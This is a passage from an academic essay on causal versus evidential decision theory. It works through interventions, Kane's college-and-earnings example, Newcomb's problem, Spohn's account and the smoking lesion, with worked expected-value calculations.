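Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, look for grounds on which a careful decision maker could make that judgement. They start with models that assign a distribution over outcomes to each available action and contain no other causal assumptions. One condition that would justify treating actions as interventions is a symmetry they call conditionally independent and identical responses, which generalises the usual assumption that observations are independent draws from the same distribution.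 But they consider this symmetry implausible in many cases. Kane's case illustrates why, since the people in the data chose their education and the people affected by the law would not.

They instead assume that other people have already taken every action now open to the decision maker and that somebody recorded the results. They call this assumption precedent. Because it is not enough by itself, they combine it with a conditional independence that the analyst finds in the data and with the independence of causal mechanisms. *Causal Inference* (2025) explains a principle of this kind as the idea that the process generating the data consists of separate modules, one for each variable, and that each module stays the same when the distributions of the other variables change. Analysts who use structural equations with independent noise and autonomy can derive the principle from them. Johnston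 and colleagues argue in roughly the opposite direction, from the principle to the use of interventions.

Looking for precedents helps in judging the politician's law. Parents have often pushed a reluctant child through college, so there are precedents for forcing a degree on Kane alone. Forcing one on everybody is a different action, which in this example would double the number of graduates, and employers might not have enough skilled jobs for them. Dawid's method assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. He notes that this rules out cases such as vaccination, where one person's treatment protects others. If graduates compete for the same jobs, it also rules out compulsory college, and 0.70 is the right probability for Kane only if the law applies to few people besides him.

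## From betting after an intervention to choosing one: causal decision theory

The politician wants to know whether to force Kane to get a degree, not to bet on his earnings. Schenone's axioms concern how Alex bets once somebody has chosen a policy, so they don't determine which policy to choose. Philosophers have studied such choices since the 1970s, usually for someone deciding about their own action. They disagree about whether that person should use the probabilities of outcomes conditional on observing the action or on bringing it about.

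### Two formulas for expected utility

Suppose Kane is deciding for himself whether to get a degree. He has the same beliefs as Alex and doesn't know whether his own ability is high. High earnings would be worth $1 million to him, low earnings nothing, and a degree would cost him $300,000 in fees and lost wages.

In evidential decision theory, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, the agent weights each outcome by its conditional probability given the action:

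V(a) = Σ P(s given a) u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states s. Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with one that reflects only what the action would bring about:

U(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) u(a, s).

If Kane's causal probabilities are Alex's intervention beliefs, the two formulas lead him to opposite choices:

| | Get a degree | Don't get a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: chance of high earnings | 0.82 | 0.38 |
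| Evidential: expected value | $520,000 | $380,000 |
| Causal: chance of high earnings | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Causal: expected value | $400,000 | $500,000 |

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in 1978, took V to measure how welcome the news of an action would be and U to measure how well the action serves the agent's goals. A degree would be good news for Kane, partly because graduates tend to be able. But going to college will not change his ability, which is already either high or low. This is the basic argument for the causal formula. The main argument against it is that, in cases like Newcomb's problem, people who follow the evidential formula end up richer.

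The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that Savage considered only problems in which the options don't affect the probabilities of the states, and that causal and evidential decision theory lead to the same choice in those problems. They also agree about the politician's law. An evidential decision theorist would condition on the law passing, which isn't evidence of Kane's ability, and so would also use 0.70.

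### What the causal probability is

Causal decision theorists have defined Pₐ in several ways. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if I did a, then s would be the case", an idea that Gibbard and Harper developed. On one set of structural equations that fits Alex's beliefs, there is a 20% chance that Kane would earn well only with a degree, a 50% chance that he would earn well either way, and a 30% chance that he would not earn well in either case. The probability that he would earn well if he got a degree is then 70%. However, such conditionals may not have definite truth values. If nobody flips a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads if flipped nor true that it would have landed tails, in which case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one.

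Brian Skyrms avoided these conditionals in work published in 1980 and 1982. Skyrms separates the factors K that the agent cannot influence from the factors C that the agent may influence, and uses ordinary conditional probabilities within each K:

U(a) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C given K and a) u(C, K, a).

If K is Kane's ability and C is his earnings, his chance of high earnings with a degree is 0.70, as in Pearl's method.

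In 1981 Lewis proposed a similar formula, U(a) = Σ P(K) u(K, a), in which each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how everything the agent cares about depends on what the agent does now. The formula works only with states of this kind. Suppose Kane used high and low earnings as his states, with their overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A degree costs $300,000 in both states, so he would conclude that it is a waste of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who uses the same reasoning to decide that studying is pointless, because the effort is wasted whether the student will pass or fail.

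James Joyce (1999) defines the causal probability by imaging, which Lewis had introduced earlier. To suppose that Kane gets a degree, we move the probability of each state without a degree to the most similar states with one. The 0.10 for able people without degrees goes to able people with degrees, and the 0.40 for less able people without degrees goes to less able people with degrees. The probability of high ability therefore stays at 0.5. Conditioning instead discards the states without a degree and scales up the probabilities of the others, which raises the probability of high ability to 0.8. Joyce's formula gives the same answer however the agent divides the world into states.

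### Ranking policies

Schenone's axioms place almost no restrictions on comparisons between different policies. Alex could satisfy all four and still prefer to forbid a degree and receive $1 rather than force one and receive $1,000, because Alex's comparisons between different policies don't affect any choice between bets after the same policy.

Schenone does not close this gap, but a short argument that is not in the paper does. It adds three assumptions. A sure sum of money is equally good after every policy, so Alex is indifferent between (p, x) and (r, x) for any sum x and any policies p and r. The same utility function u describes Alex's attitude to money after every policy. Finally, every bet has a certain equivalent, which is a sure sum that Alex finds exactly as good as the bet after the same policy. (This is true whenever u is continuous.)

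Let c be the certain equivalent of bet f after policy p, and d the certain equivalent of bet g after policy r. Then

u(c) = Σ μₚ(x) u(f(x)) and u(d) = Σ μᵣ(x) u(g(x)).

Alex finds (p, f) as good as (p, c), which is as good as (r, c), since a sure sum is equally good after every policy. Alex also finds (r, g) as good as (r, d). So Alex prefers (p, f) to (r, g) exactly when c is larger than d. Because u is increasing, this means that

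(p, f) ≻ (r, g) exactly when Σ μₚ(x) u(f(x)) > Σ μᵣ(x) u(g(x)).

Alex therefore ranks policies and bets together by their expected utility under the intervention beliefs. Suppose Alex holds a bet that pays $1 if Kane earns well, and values money in proportion to its amount. The bet is worth 70 cents if Alex forces a degree, 60 cents if Alex leaves Kane alone and 50 cents if Alex forbids a degree, so Alex would pay up to 10 cents to force a degree on Kane. Robin would pay nothing, because the bet is worth 60 cents to Robin in all three cases.

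Payoffs can also depend on the forced variables, as they do when a degree is expensive. If F assigns a payoff to every complete state, the value of a policy is

U(p) = Σ μₚ(x) u(F(p, x)),

where p supplies the forced values and x the rest. With the payoffs from Kane's own decision, forbidding a degree is worth $500,000, leaving him alone $450,000 and forcing a degree $400,000. If Alex also satisfies the invariance axiom, the μₚ are do-probabilities, and choosing the policy with the highest U(p) is the interventionist form of causal decision theory.

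However, the ranking does not depend on the invariance axiom. If Alex thinks being in an experiment cancels out the benefit of a forced degree, Alex should pay nothing to force one, but someone using do-probabilities would pay up to 10 cents.

The argument uses none of the four axioms, but one of them, acyclicity, prevents the ranking from turning into evidential decision theory. Suppose Alex's beliefs after forcing any values were always the same as after observing them, so that forcing a degree raised the probability of high ability to 0.8. Ranking policies by expected utility would then mean ranking them by how good they are as news. But if two variables remained correlated once Alex had forced all the others, forcing either one would change Alex's beliefs about the other. Each would then be a direct cause of the other, which acyclicity forbids. A decision maker who satisfies the axiom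 can therefore treat forcing and observing alike only if no two variables are correlated in this way.

Philosophers have also proved full representation theorems that derive causal decision theory from preferences. Brad Armendt published one in 1986, and Joyce's 1999 theorem yields either the causal or the evidential theory, depending on how we interpret the probability in it. The argument above is much more modest, because it assumes that Alex maximises expected utility after each policy.

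### Interventions that matter in themselves

The assumption about sure sums is the most restrictive of the three. A politician who dislikes coercion would rather have $50 and leave Kane alone than have $50 and force him through college. If avoiding coercion is always worth the same sum, and the politician values money in proportion to its amount, we can subtract that sum from every payoff after a forced degree. No such correction works if the politician wouldn't force anyone for any amount of money.

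The assumption also fails if the decision maker cares about the variables themselves. If Alex wants Kane to do well, Alex would rather get $50 after a forced degree than after a forbidden one, because the degree makes Kane more likely to be rich. This hardly matters when the decision maker is a statistical model, which has no stake in Kane's life. The politician can put a monetary value on each outcome and use these values as the payoffs. For a person, we would have to let utility depend on the variables, as Halpern and Piermont do, which would again make it harder to tell beliefs from values.

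Comparing policies by expected utility also requires the assumption of a common utility function, although Schenone describes it as "not strictly needed" and as a way to simplify some proofs. Suppose the person who thinks a degree has no effect on earnings becomes more cautious about money after forbidding one. Their certain equivalent of the $100 bet on Kane's earnings is $60 after forcing a degree, but only $36 after forbidding one. They would choose to force the degree, even though they don't believe it would do Kane any good.

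### States that list the result of every action

We can also keep Savage's theory unchanged by building the effects of actions into the states, as Edi Karni does in papers from 2006 and 2017. In Schenone's translation of Karni's models, a state is a function s that gives each policy an outcome, meaning a value for every variable. Schenone adds a consistency condition: if a policy forces Kane to have a degree, every state must give that policy an outcome in which he has one. Karni imposes a similar condition on preferences, so it describes what the decision maker believes, while Schenone makes it part of the setup. Karni's aim also differs, since the papers derive expected utility and do not define causes.

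The two approaches lead to the same ranking of policies. To find the intervention belief for a policy p from probabilities over Karni's states, we add up the probabilities of all the states in which p leads to a given outcome:

μₚ(x) = the total probability of the states s with s(p) = x.

The expected utility of p depends only on these totals, not on how the results of one policy are related to the results of another. Suppose Alex thinks Kane has a 0.70 chance of high earnings after a forced degree and a 0.50 chance after a forbidden one. The probability that Kane would earn well either way can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50, so the probability that he would earn well only with a degree can also be anywhere in that range. Neither probability affects the value Alex assigns to either policy. Conversely, any family of intervention beliefs corresponds to at least one distribution over Karni's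 states, for example one that treats the results of different policies as independent.

Lewis's dependency hypotheses do the same work in philosophy, but they need not fix the outcome of each action. A hypothesis can give only the chances, such as a 0.9 chance of high earnings with a degree and 0.7 without. A causal model is therefore a natural candidate for a dependency hypothesis, and an agent can spread their belief over several models. This is an advantage over Schenone's framework. Suppose Sam gives equal probability to Alex's view that education affects earnings and Robin's view that expected earnings affect education. Sam's chance of high earnings is

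The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65 after a forced degree and 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55 after a forbidden one.

Sam can use these figures to choose a policy but has no acyclic causal graph. With Kane's ability fixed, forcing education changes Sam's beliefs about earnings because Alex may be right, and forcing earnings changes Sam's beliefs about education because Robin may be right. Under Schenone's definition, education and earnings are therefore direct causes of each other, which violates the acyclicity axiom.

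Adding a variable for whether Alex or Robin is right doesn't help, because a direct cause needs to make a difference at only one setting of the other variables. Education would still cause earnings when Alex is right, and earnings would still cause education when Robin is right. Sam's uncertainty is reasonable, and the axiom is too strict for anyone who hasn't settled which way an arrow points. The ranking of policies still applies to Sam, because it doesn't require a graph.

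### Whether Kane can intervene on himself

Alex's decision to force a degree comes from outside Kane's life, so it is easy to see as an intervention. Kane's own decision is harder to classify, because he thinks ability influences who goes to college.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the dispute between the two decision theories comes down to this question. They add a variable I to the causal graph, with an arrow into education, to stand for an action that brings the degree about. Because nothing else in the graph causes I, it is independent of everything it does not affect, so it provides no evidence about ability. Kane's chance of high earnings is 0.82 if he conditions on getting a degree and 0.70 if he conditions on an intervention that gives him one. Both camps could then use Jeffrey's formula and disagree only about which event to condition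 on. Glymour and Meek trace the dispute to "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when someone decides, in a passage quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*.

*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2016) extended this proposal, which would turn a deadlock over principles into a question about how decisions come about. But Kane seems to have evidence that he is not intervening. People like him have usually chosen according to their ability, and he has no reason to think he is an exception.

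A defender can reply, as Stern's *The Chances of Choices* explains, that a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the model causes it, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, Kane may well be confident that he is not intervening, but he should set that possibility aside and choose as if he were.

Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises two objections that this reply does not answer. First, an intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of the action that is independent of its other causes. If Kane's upbringing and abilities completely determine whether he goes to college, no such cause exists and he cannot intervene, but he still has a decision to make. Second, robots also face decisions without having the kind of freedom that the reply requires, and many people study decision theory in order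 to program them.

The other objection is that an independent cause may exist but have nothing to do with the agent's deliberation. Schwarz's example is a random electromagnetic fluctuation in the muscles, which can make someone reach for one thing instead of another. It counts as an intervention because it is independent of the person's character and circumstances, but the person does not control it. A clerical error that enrols Kane in college would also count, but it would be strange if he had to decide whether to go by asking what he could expect after such an error.

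Both objections assume that an intervention must actually occur. Hitchcock suggested in 1996 that agents should only pretend that their actions are free of causal influence, and pretending requires no fluctuation or clerical error. Kane would suppose that he gets a degree and that his ability had no part in it. But the agent is then no longer using Jeffrey's formula, which was what made Glymour and Meek's proposal attractive. As Stern notes, if interventions are purely hypothetical and have probability zero, a do-probability is not a true conditional probability. The agent is instead making a counterfactual supposition, much as in Joyce's version of causal decision theory.

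In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber tries to show that do-probabilities are conditional probabilities after all. Huber starts with a distribution that gives positive probability to worlds in which some structural equations fail. When Kane intervenes to get a degree, he learns that he has one and that every equation except the one for education holds. According to Huber, conditioning on this information gives the do-probabilities, and so does imaging. Glymour and Meek's causal decision theory would then be a kind of evidential decision theory in which Kane uses all his evidence, including the fact that he brought about the action himself.

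Huber's result needs the further premise that the noise terms are independent of which equations hold. Giving every world a positive probability does not guarantee this independence. If people who override their usual inclinations tend to be more able than others, learning that Kane has intervened is evidence of high ability, and conditioning on it does not give the do-probability. Huber's related note, *Intervening is Conditioning*, makes the more cautious claim that probabilities after an intervention "can be considered" conditional probabilities. This is true for an agent who already regards the intervention as independent of everything it does not affect.

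### Interventions as evidence about the causal model

An agent who is unsure which causal model is true may have good reason to reject that independence. Schwarz develops an objection from Stern's earlier work with an example about smoking and cancer, in which a common cause links the two and smoking itself does no harm. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under one, the agent has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. Under the other, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, and cancer has an overall probability of 0.5. But an intervention to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of cancer given the intervention is therefore

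0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the agent uses Jeffrey's formula, they will avoid smoking even though they are certain it does not cause cancer, so conditioning on interventions has not produced causal decision theory.

Stern makes the same point with an example that involves no decision. You know that one of two meteorologists is right, but not which. One puts the chances of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, the other puts them at 0.4 each, and both treat the rain and the bad air as independent. If you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first meteorologist more, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. So a person can be certain that two events are causally unconnected and still reasonably treat one as evidence of the other. The rule that Glymour and Meek rely on applies to objective chances, not to the beliefs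 of someone who is unsure what the chances are.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, responds by combining interventions with Lewis's formula. Each K is now a causal model, and the agent conditions on an intervention within each model:

U(a) = Σ P(K) Σ P(o given do(a) and K) u(o),

where o runs over the outcomes. The probabilities P(K) don't change with the action, so the agent no longer gives an action credit for being evidence about which model is true. In the smoking example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever the agent does.

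Schwarz argues that interventions are now redundant. Kane's ability is fixed by the time he decides, so we can treat high and low ability as two hypotheses. Ordinary conditioning on a degree then gives a probability of high earnings of 0.9 if his ability is high and 0.5 if it is low, and the average is 0.70. This calculation doesn't use an intervention, so it doesn't matter whether one is possible. The result is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

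Schwarz is right about this case, but the simplification works only if the hypotheses are detailed enough. If Robin's view is correct and the hypotheses distinguish people only by ability, a degree still has a 0.2 advantage because people who expect to earn well choose to study. Kane's hypotheses would also have to specify whatever settled his earnings early on. To know which factors to include, he needs the causal knowledge that an intervention would otherwise encode.

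He may also lack the probabilities that such a detailed division requires. In the front-door case, where nobody has measured ability, an analyst can calculate that a forced degree gives a 0.64 chance of high earnings without knowing how earnings depend on ability. Stern's theory is meant for such "small world" decisions, where people reason with only a few variables. Interventions are therefore useful to any agent who lacks a complete description of the relevant causes, though an agent who has one can do without them.

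As Huber points out, a drawback of Stern's formula is that its recommendations can depend on how the agent divides the possibilities. Huber suggests giving each possible world its own causal laws. An agent could then condition on what would be true after an intervention without first assuming any one causal model, and could use a formula that works for every division.

### Chances of one's own choices

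In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern returns to Glymour and Meek's original idea and looks for a condition under which Jeffrey's formula does give causal recommendations. The smoking example depends on the two hypotheses disagreeing about the chance of the action. If every hypothesis gives the action a the same chance c, and treats a as independent of some state y, then the agent's overall beliefs also make them independent:

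P(a given y) = Σ wᵢ c Pᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(y) = c,

where wᵢ is the agent's probability for hypothesis i. Performing the action then provides no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Stern considers two requirements that would ensure this. Under "chance transparency", a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option. Under "chance indifference", it is genuine only if all the options have the same chance, so that nothing inclines the agent toward any one of them in advance.

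Only the stronger requirement, chance indifference, also deals with foreknowledge. Suppose a pregnant agent learns from an oracle that the baby will be born underweight. Smoking can cause low weight, and so can a genetic condition with a worse prognosis. Given the oracle's news, intervening to smoke therefore lowers the agent's probability for the genetic condition. Jeffrey's formula could then favour smoking, even though smoking cannot change the baby's genes. Chance transparency does not prevent this, because the agent may know all the chances exactly. Under chance indifference, the oracle's news raises the chance of smoking above one half, so the agent no longer has a genuine choice. Stern argues that the agent should instead reason as if something outside the model had caused the low weight.

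Kane would fail both requirements if he took the frequencies among people like him as the chances of his own choice. His chance of choosing college is 0.8 if he is able and 0.2 if he is not, and he doesn't know which. Stern would have him disregard this and choose as if his ability had no influence on his choice. Stern admits that chance indifference may be naive about human action, and says that its failure could become an argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach. That argument would be too hasty, because Stern's 2017 formula gives causal recommendations without any condition on the chances of choices, as long as the agent has no foreknowledge. Only someone who keeps Jeffrey's formula needs chance indifference for ordinary decisions.

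Schenone's framework avoids the spurious evidence in another way. A policy has no probability, so choosing it cannot make one hypothesis more likely than another. This fits the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that people cannot assign probabilities to their own actions while they deliberate. Joyce disagrees, but adds that causal decision theory does not need such probabilities. Leaving them out makes no difference to Alex, who stands outside Kane's life. Kane's situation is different because his education is one of the variables on the list, with a probability of 0.5 if nobody intervenes. He can use the ranking of policies only if he first decides to treat his own choice as a policy, which none of Schenone's axioms requires.

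## Newcomb's problem and similar cases

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which it matters whether an agent treats their own choice as an intervention. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the *Journal of Philosophy* called the reaction "Newcombmania".

Suppose Jo can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast Jo's choice. If the predictor forecast that Jo would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million in that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. Jo knows all this.

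There is a good argument for each choice. People who take one box almost always find the million, and people who take both almost always get only $1,000, so Jo should take one. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case Jo gets $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick reviewed readers' letters about the problem in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers to write in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the problem impossible or inconsistent.

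### Three calculations

Schenone does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but the framework can model it with three variables. Let D be Jo's disposition, C Jo's choice and M the prediction. Each is 1 for one box and 0 for two, so the million is in the opaque box when M = 1. Jo's disposition influences both the choice and the prediction, and neither of those influences the other:

C ← D → M.

Schwarz uses the same structure and points out that a predictor can be wrong either by misreading the disposition or because the person acts out of character. To include both kinds of error, suppose D is 1 with probability 0.5, and C and M each match D with probability 0.99, independently of each other. Suppose also that Jo values money in proportion to its amount and satisfies all four of Schenone's axioms, with the screening-off axiom in its corrected form.

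If Jo conditions on taking one box, the million is there if both the choice and the prediction match the disposition or if neither does:

P(M=1 given C=1) = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

Taking one box is therefore worth $980,200. The probability of the million given that Jo takes both boxes is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so taking both is worth $19,800 + $1,000 = $20,800.

If Jo instead forces C, the choice is no longer evidence of the disposition, and the probability of the million stays at 0.5. The expected value is then $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

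Finally, suppose Jo can force D before the predictor makes the forecast and then let the choice follow. The one-boxing disposition gives a 0.99 chance of the million and a 0.01 chance that Jo acts out of character and also takes the $1,000, so it is worth $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. The two-boxing disposition is worth $10,000 + $990 = $10,990.

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the choice C | $980,200 | $20,800 |
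| Forcing the choice C | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Forcing the disposition D | $990,010 | $10,990 |

Forcing the disposition favours one box because the disposition is upstream of the prediction, meaning that a path of arrows leads from D to M. No such path leads from C to M, so forcing the choice cannot put the million in the box.

These verdicts hardly depend on the numbers. Forcing C favours two boxes by exactly $1,000, whatever the probability of the million. Forcing D favours one box as long as C and M each match D more than half the time. Conditioning favours one box if the prediction is right with a probability above 0.5005, as many of Nozick's correspondents calculated. In this model, that requires C and M each to match D only about 52% of the time.

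The model excludes a perfect predictor, because Schenone requires every combination of values to be possible. This exclusion matters to philosophers who think that taking one box is obviously right when the prediction is certain to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that certainty doesn't change the problem, since Jo would still have done better by taking both boxes.

### Committing in advance

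Forcing D and forcing C are different policies. A person who hears about the experiment a year before the prediction might be able to change their disposition, but a person standing in front of the boxes cannot change what the predictor has already seen. Schenone's framework can rank both kinds of policy, but it does not represent time, so it cannot determine which of them is still available to Jo.

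Causal decision theorists can therefore agree that it pays to commit early. If nobody intervenes, Jo's prospects are worth 500,000 + 500 = $500,500. Before the predictor makes the forecast, Jo should be willing to pay up to $489,510 for a pill that guarantees the one-boxing disposition. Several of Nozick's correspondents likewise said they would try to settle on one box if the prediction came after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both if it came before.

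The disagreement is about what Jo should do later, in front of the boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise on which it is rational to develop a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. On this view, a two-boxer may have prepared badly but is still right to take both boxes in their present circumstances.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* supports this separation with the example of someone who receives a reward whenever they believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The reward makes the belief worth having, but it doesn't make the argument any better. The essay uses such cases to argue against calling choices reasonable because the agents who make them end up with the most money.

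A one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's predictor does not reward any particular way of reasoning, because anyone who will take one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. This is a fair reply to the comparison with fallacies, but it doesn't answer the two-boxer's main point that Jo can no longer affect the prediction.

One-boxers also ask why two-boxers, if they are so clever, aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that someone who is good at predicting behaviour can reward irrationality if they want to.

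Lewis concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral too. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that evidential decision theory rejects. Making that choice would then be excellent evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory would recommend it, which makes the announcement self-contradictory. An evidential decision theorist can therefore never expect a predictor to reward the choice they consider irrational, at least not richly enough to outweigh everything else. Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of what the riches show.

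The argument from riches is weaker than it sounds because, as the economist William Bamberger pointed out in one of the letters, it compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two. Jo needs to compare the two options open to one person. Taking both boxes gets Jo $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not. Using the averages to choose between these options assumes the evidential formula, which is the point in dispute.

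Two-boxers might add that their theory leads to poor results only when people cannot bind themselves in advance. The philosopher Christopher Meacham argued against accepting this kind of excuse in his 2010 paper *Binding and Its Consequences*. If he is right, being willing to buy the pill does not by itself excuse the two-boxer's losses.

### Spohn's case for one box

Wolfgang Spohn rejected the compromise. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to find the complaint that the problem rewards irrationality "self-pitying". *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box once we distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out.

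Spohn introduces the distinction with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you don't have to drink anything to get the money. But you know that by noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist is asking for a decision before midnight. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and its benefits far outweigh its harms. A rational person therefore decides to drink, and does so at noon.

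To apply this to the boxes, we can add Jo's decision Q to the list of variables, between the disposition and the choice. The answer then depends on what the predictor detects. In a model by the philosopher Ellery Eells, the predictor responds to some earlier cause of the decision:

M ← D → Q → C.

Forcing Q then leaves the probability of the million at 0.5. If Jo carries out 99% of decisions, deciding on one box is worth $500,010 and deciding on two is worth $500,990. In Spohn's model, the predictor responds to the decision, so Q takes the place of D in the original model. Deciding on one box is then worth $990,010 and deciding on two is worth $10,990. All the arrows run forward in time, and Jo uses the causal formula.

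The obvious objection to Spohn's account is that Jo starts deliberating only in front of the boxes, when it is too late for the decision to influence the prediction. Spohn suggests that Jo may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to our belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most of us held before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. It is weak because if deliberation only uncovers an old commitment, Jo isn't choosing it now. If Jo finds no such commitment, any decision made now comes after the prediction, and Spohn's own method then favours taking two boxes.

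Even a committed Jo could work out that, with D fixed at 1, forcing one box is worth $990,000 and forcing two is worth $991,000. Spohn rules out such reconsideration because, in his view, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and anyone who expects to decide again has not yet decided. This plausibly describes firm resolve and explains why a resolute person doesn't take the extra $1,000, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't take it.

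Other theories avoid the timing problem by having agents choose something that has no date. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes "logical" decision theories, in which agents choose as though they were determining the output of their own decision algorithm. That output is a logical fact that influences both the prediction and the act, so it lies upstream of M even when Jo is already in front of the boxes. If we replace D with this output, the calculation favours taking one box. But it is much harder to say what it means to force a logical fact than to force a disposition, which a pill could do at least in principle.

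### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists often compare Newcomb's problem with a medical case. Suppose a lesion inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The graph is the same as before, with the lesion in place of D, smoking in place of C and cancer in place of M. Conditioning on smoking raises the probability of cancer, but forcing someone to smoke does not, so someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop.

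In Nozick's version, a man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a tendency towards scholarship and a fatal disease in a person's mid-thirties. The man would prefer an academic career, but considers becoming a baseball player because doing so would be evidence that he doesn't have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does can change who his father is. The case persuaded Nozick that a decision should depend on whether an action influences a state, not on whether the action is evidence for that state.

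Nozick also warned against settling a hard case just by pointing to an easy one with the same structure. Newcomb's problem and the lesion case differ in at least one relevant way. Nobody can acquire or lose a lesion by deciding to, but people can sometimes decide what sort of person to be. Forcing D is therefore a realistic option in Newcomb's problem but not in the lesion case. Spohn makes the point with a variation in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person should then try not to have the desire, just as they should try to have the one-boxing disposition.

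Eells used cases like these to argue that evidential decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory. If the lesion works by producing a craving, someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion and learns nothing more about it from choosing to smoke. The same holds for Jo. If Jo knows that D = 1, the chance of the million is 0.99 conditional on either choice, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $991,000. If Jo knows that D = 0, the expected values are $10,000 and $11,000.

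This "tickle defence" works only for people who know themselves well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and Paul Horwich objected that an agent may not know how these lead to a choice. If the predictor knows more than Jo about how Jo makes decisions, Jo can still learn something from the choice, and the two theories can still lead to different choices.

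### When forcing a choice is still evidence

Some one-boxers would not accept the calculation for forcing C, because they trust the predictor to have foreseen the choice however it comes about. Suppose Jo agrees, and gives the million a probability of 0.98 after forcing one box and 0.02 after forcing two, whatever the disposition. One box is then worth $980,000 and two are worth $21,000.

Jo's belief about M still follows C when D is held fixed by intervention, so C is a direct cause of M under Schenone's definition. Jo might protest that choices don't affect the past and that the forced choice is only evidence of what the predictor did. But Schenone's definition excludes that distinction because it reduces causal beliefs to how beliefs respond to forcing. The graph becomes D → C → M, which has no loop, so Jo can satisfy all the axioms while apparently believing in backward causation.

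Some people do believe in backward causation. Several letters to Nozick argued that if a predictor like this existed, we might have to revise our views about whether causes can work backwards. Newcomb tried to make this position more awkward by having the predictor write down a whole number, with the million paid only if the number is prime, since a choice surely cannot make a number prime. Nozick answered that the choice would only have to affect which number the predictor wrote.

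Jo might instead think that a forced choice C is still a sign of the disposition D, and a sign of the prediction only for that reason. Forcing C would then change Jo's beliefs about D, so C would be a direct cause of D. But D is a direct cause of C, so this would violate acyclicity. Jo must therefore either accept an arrow from the choice to the prediction or give up an axiom.

Treating the dispute this way is reasonable if one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what causes what. But many one-boxers agree that the prediction is causally independent of the choice and still think Jo should take one box. They can use the framework only by denying that Jo's choice is a policy. The probabilities they use are then Jo's conditional beliefs, and they disagree with two-boxers about which beliefs should guide action, which Schenone's axioms don't address.

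### A predictor who foresees the intervention

The best policy in the model is to force D to be 1 and C to be 0. The predictor sees a one-boxer, but Jo takes both boxes, and the expected prize is $991,000. Some of the letter writers hoped to do something like this by sincerely deciding to take one box and then changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick said that they "gave the predictor too little credit".

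The policy looks so good because the model includes a predictor who reads Jo's disposition but knows nothing about Jo's plans to override it. Suppose there is a chance q that the predictor also finds out which choice Jo is going to force, and otherwise goes by the disposition as before. The probability of the million is then q + 0.5(1 − q) if Jo forces one box and 0.5(1 − q) if Jo forces two. The difference is q, so one box is better whenever

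q × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

that is, whenever the predictor has more than one chance in a thousand of foreseeing the intervention. The case for taking both boxes by forcing C thus depends on an almost complete separation between the intervention and everything the predictor can detect.

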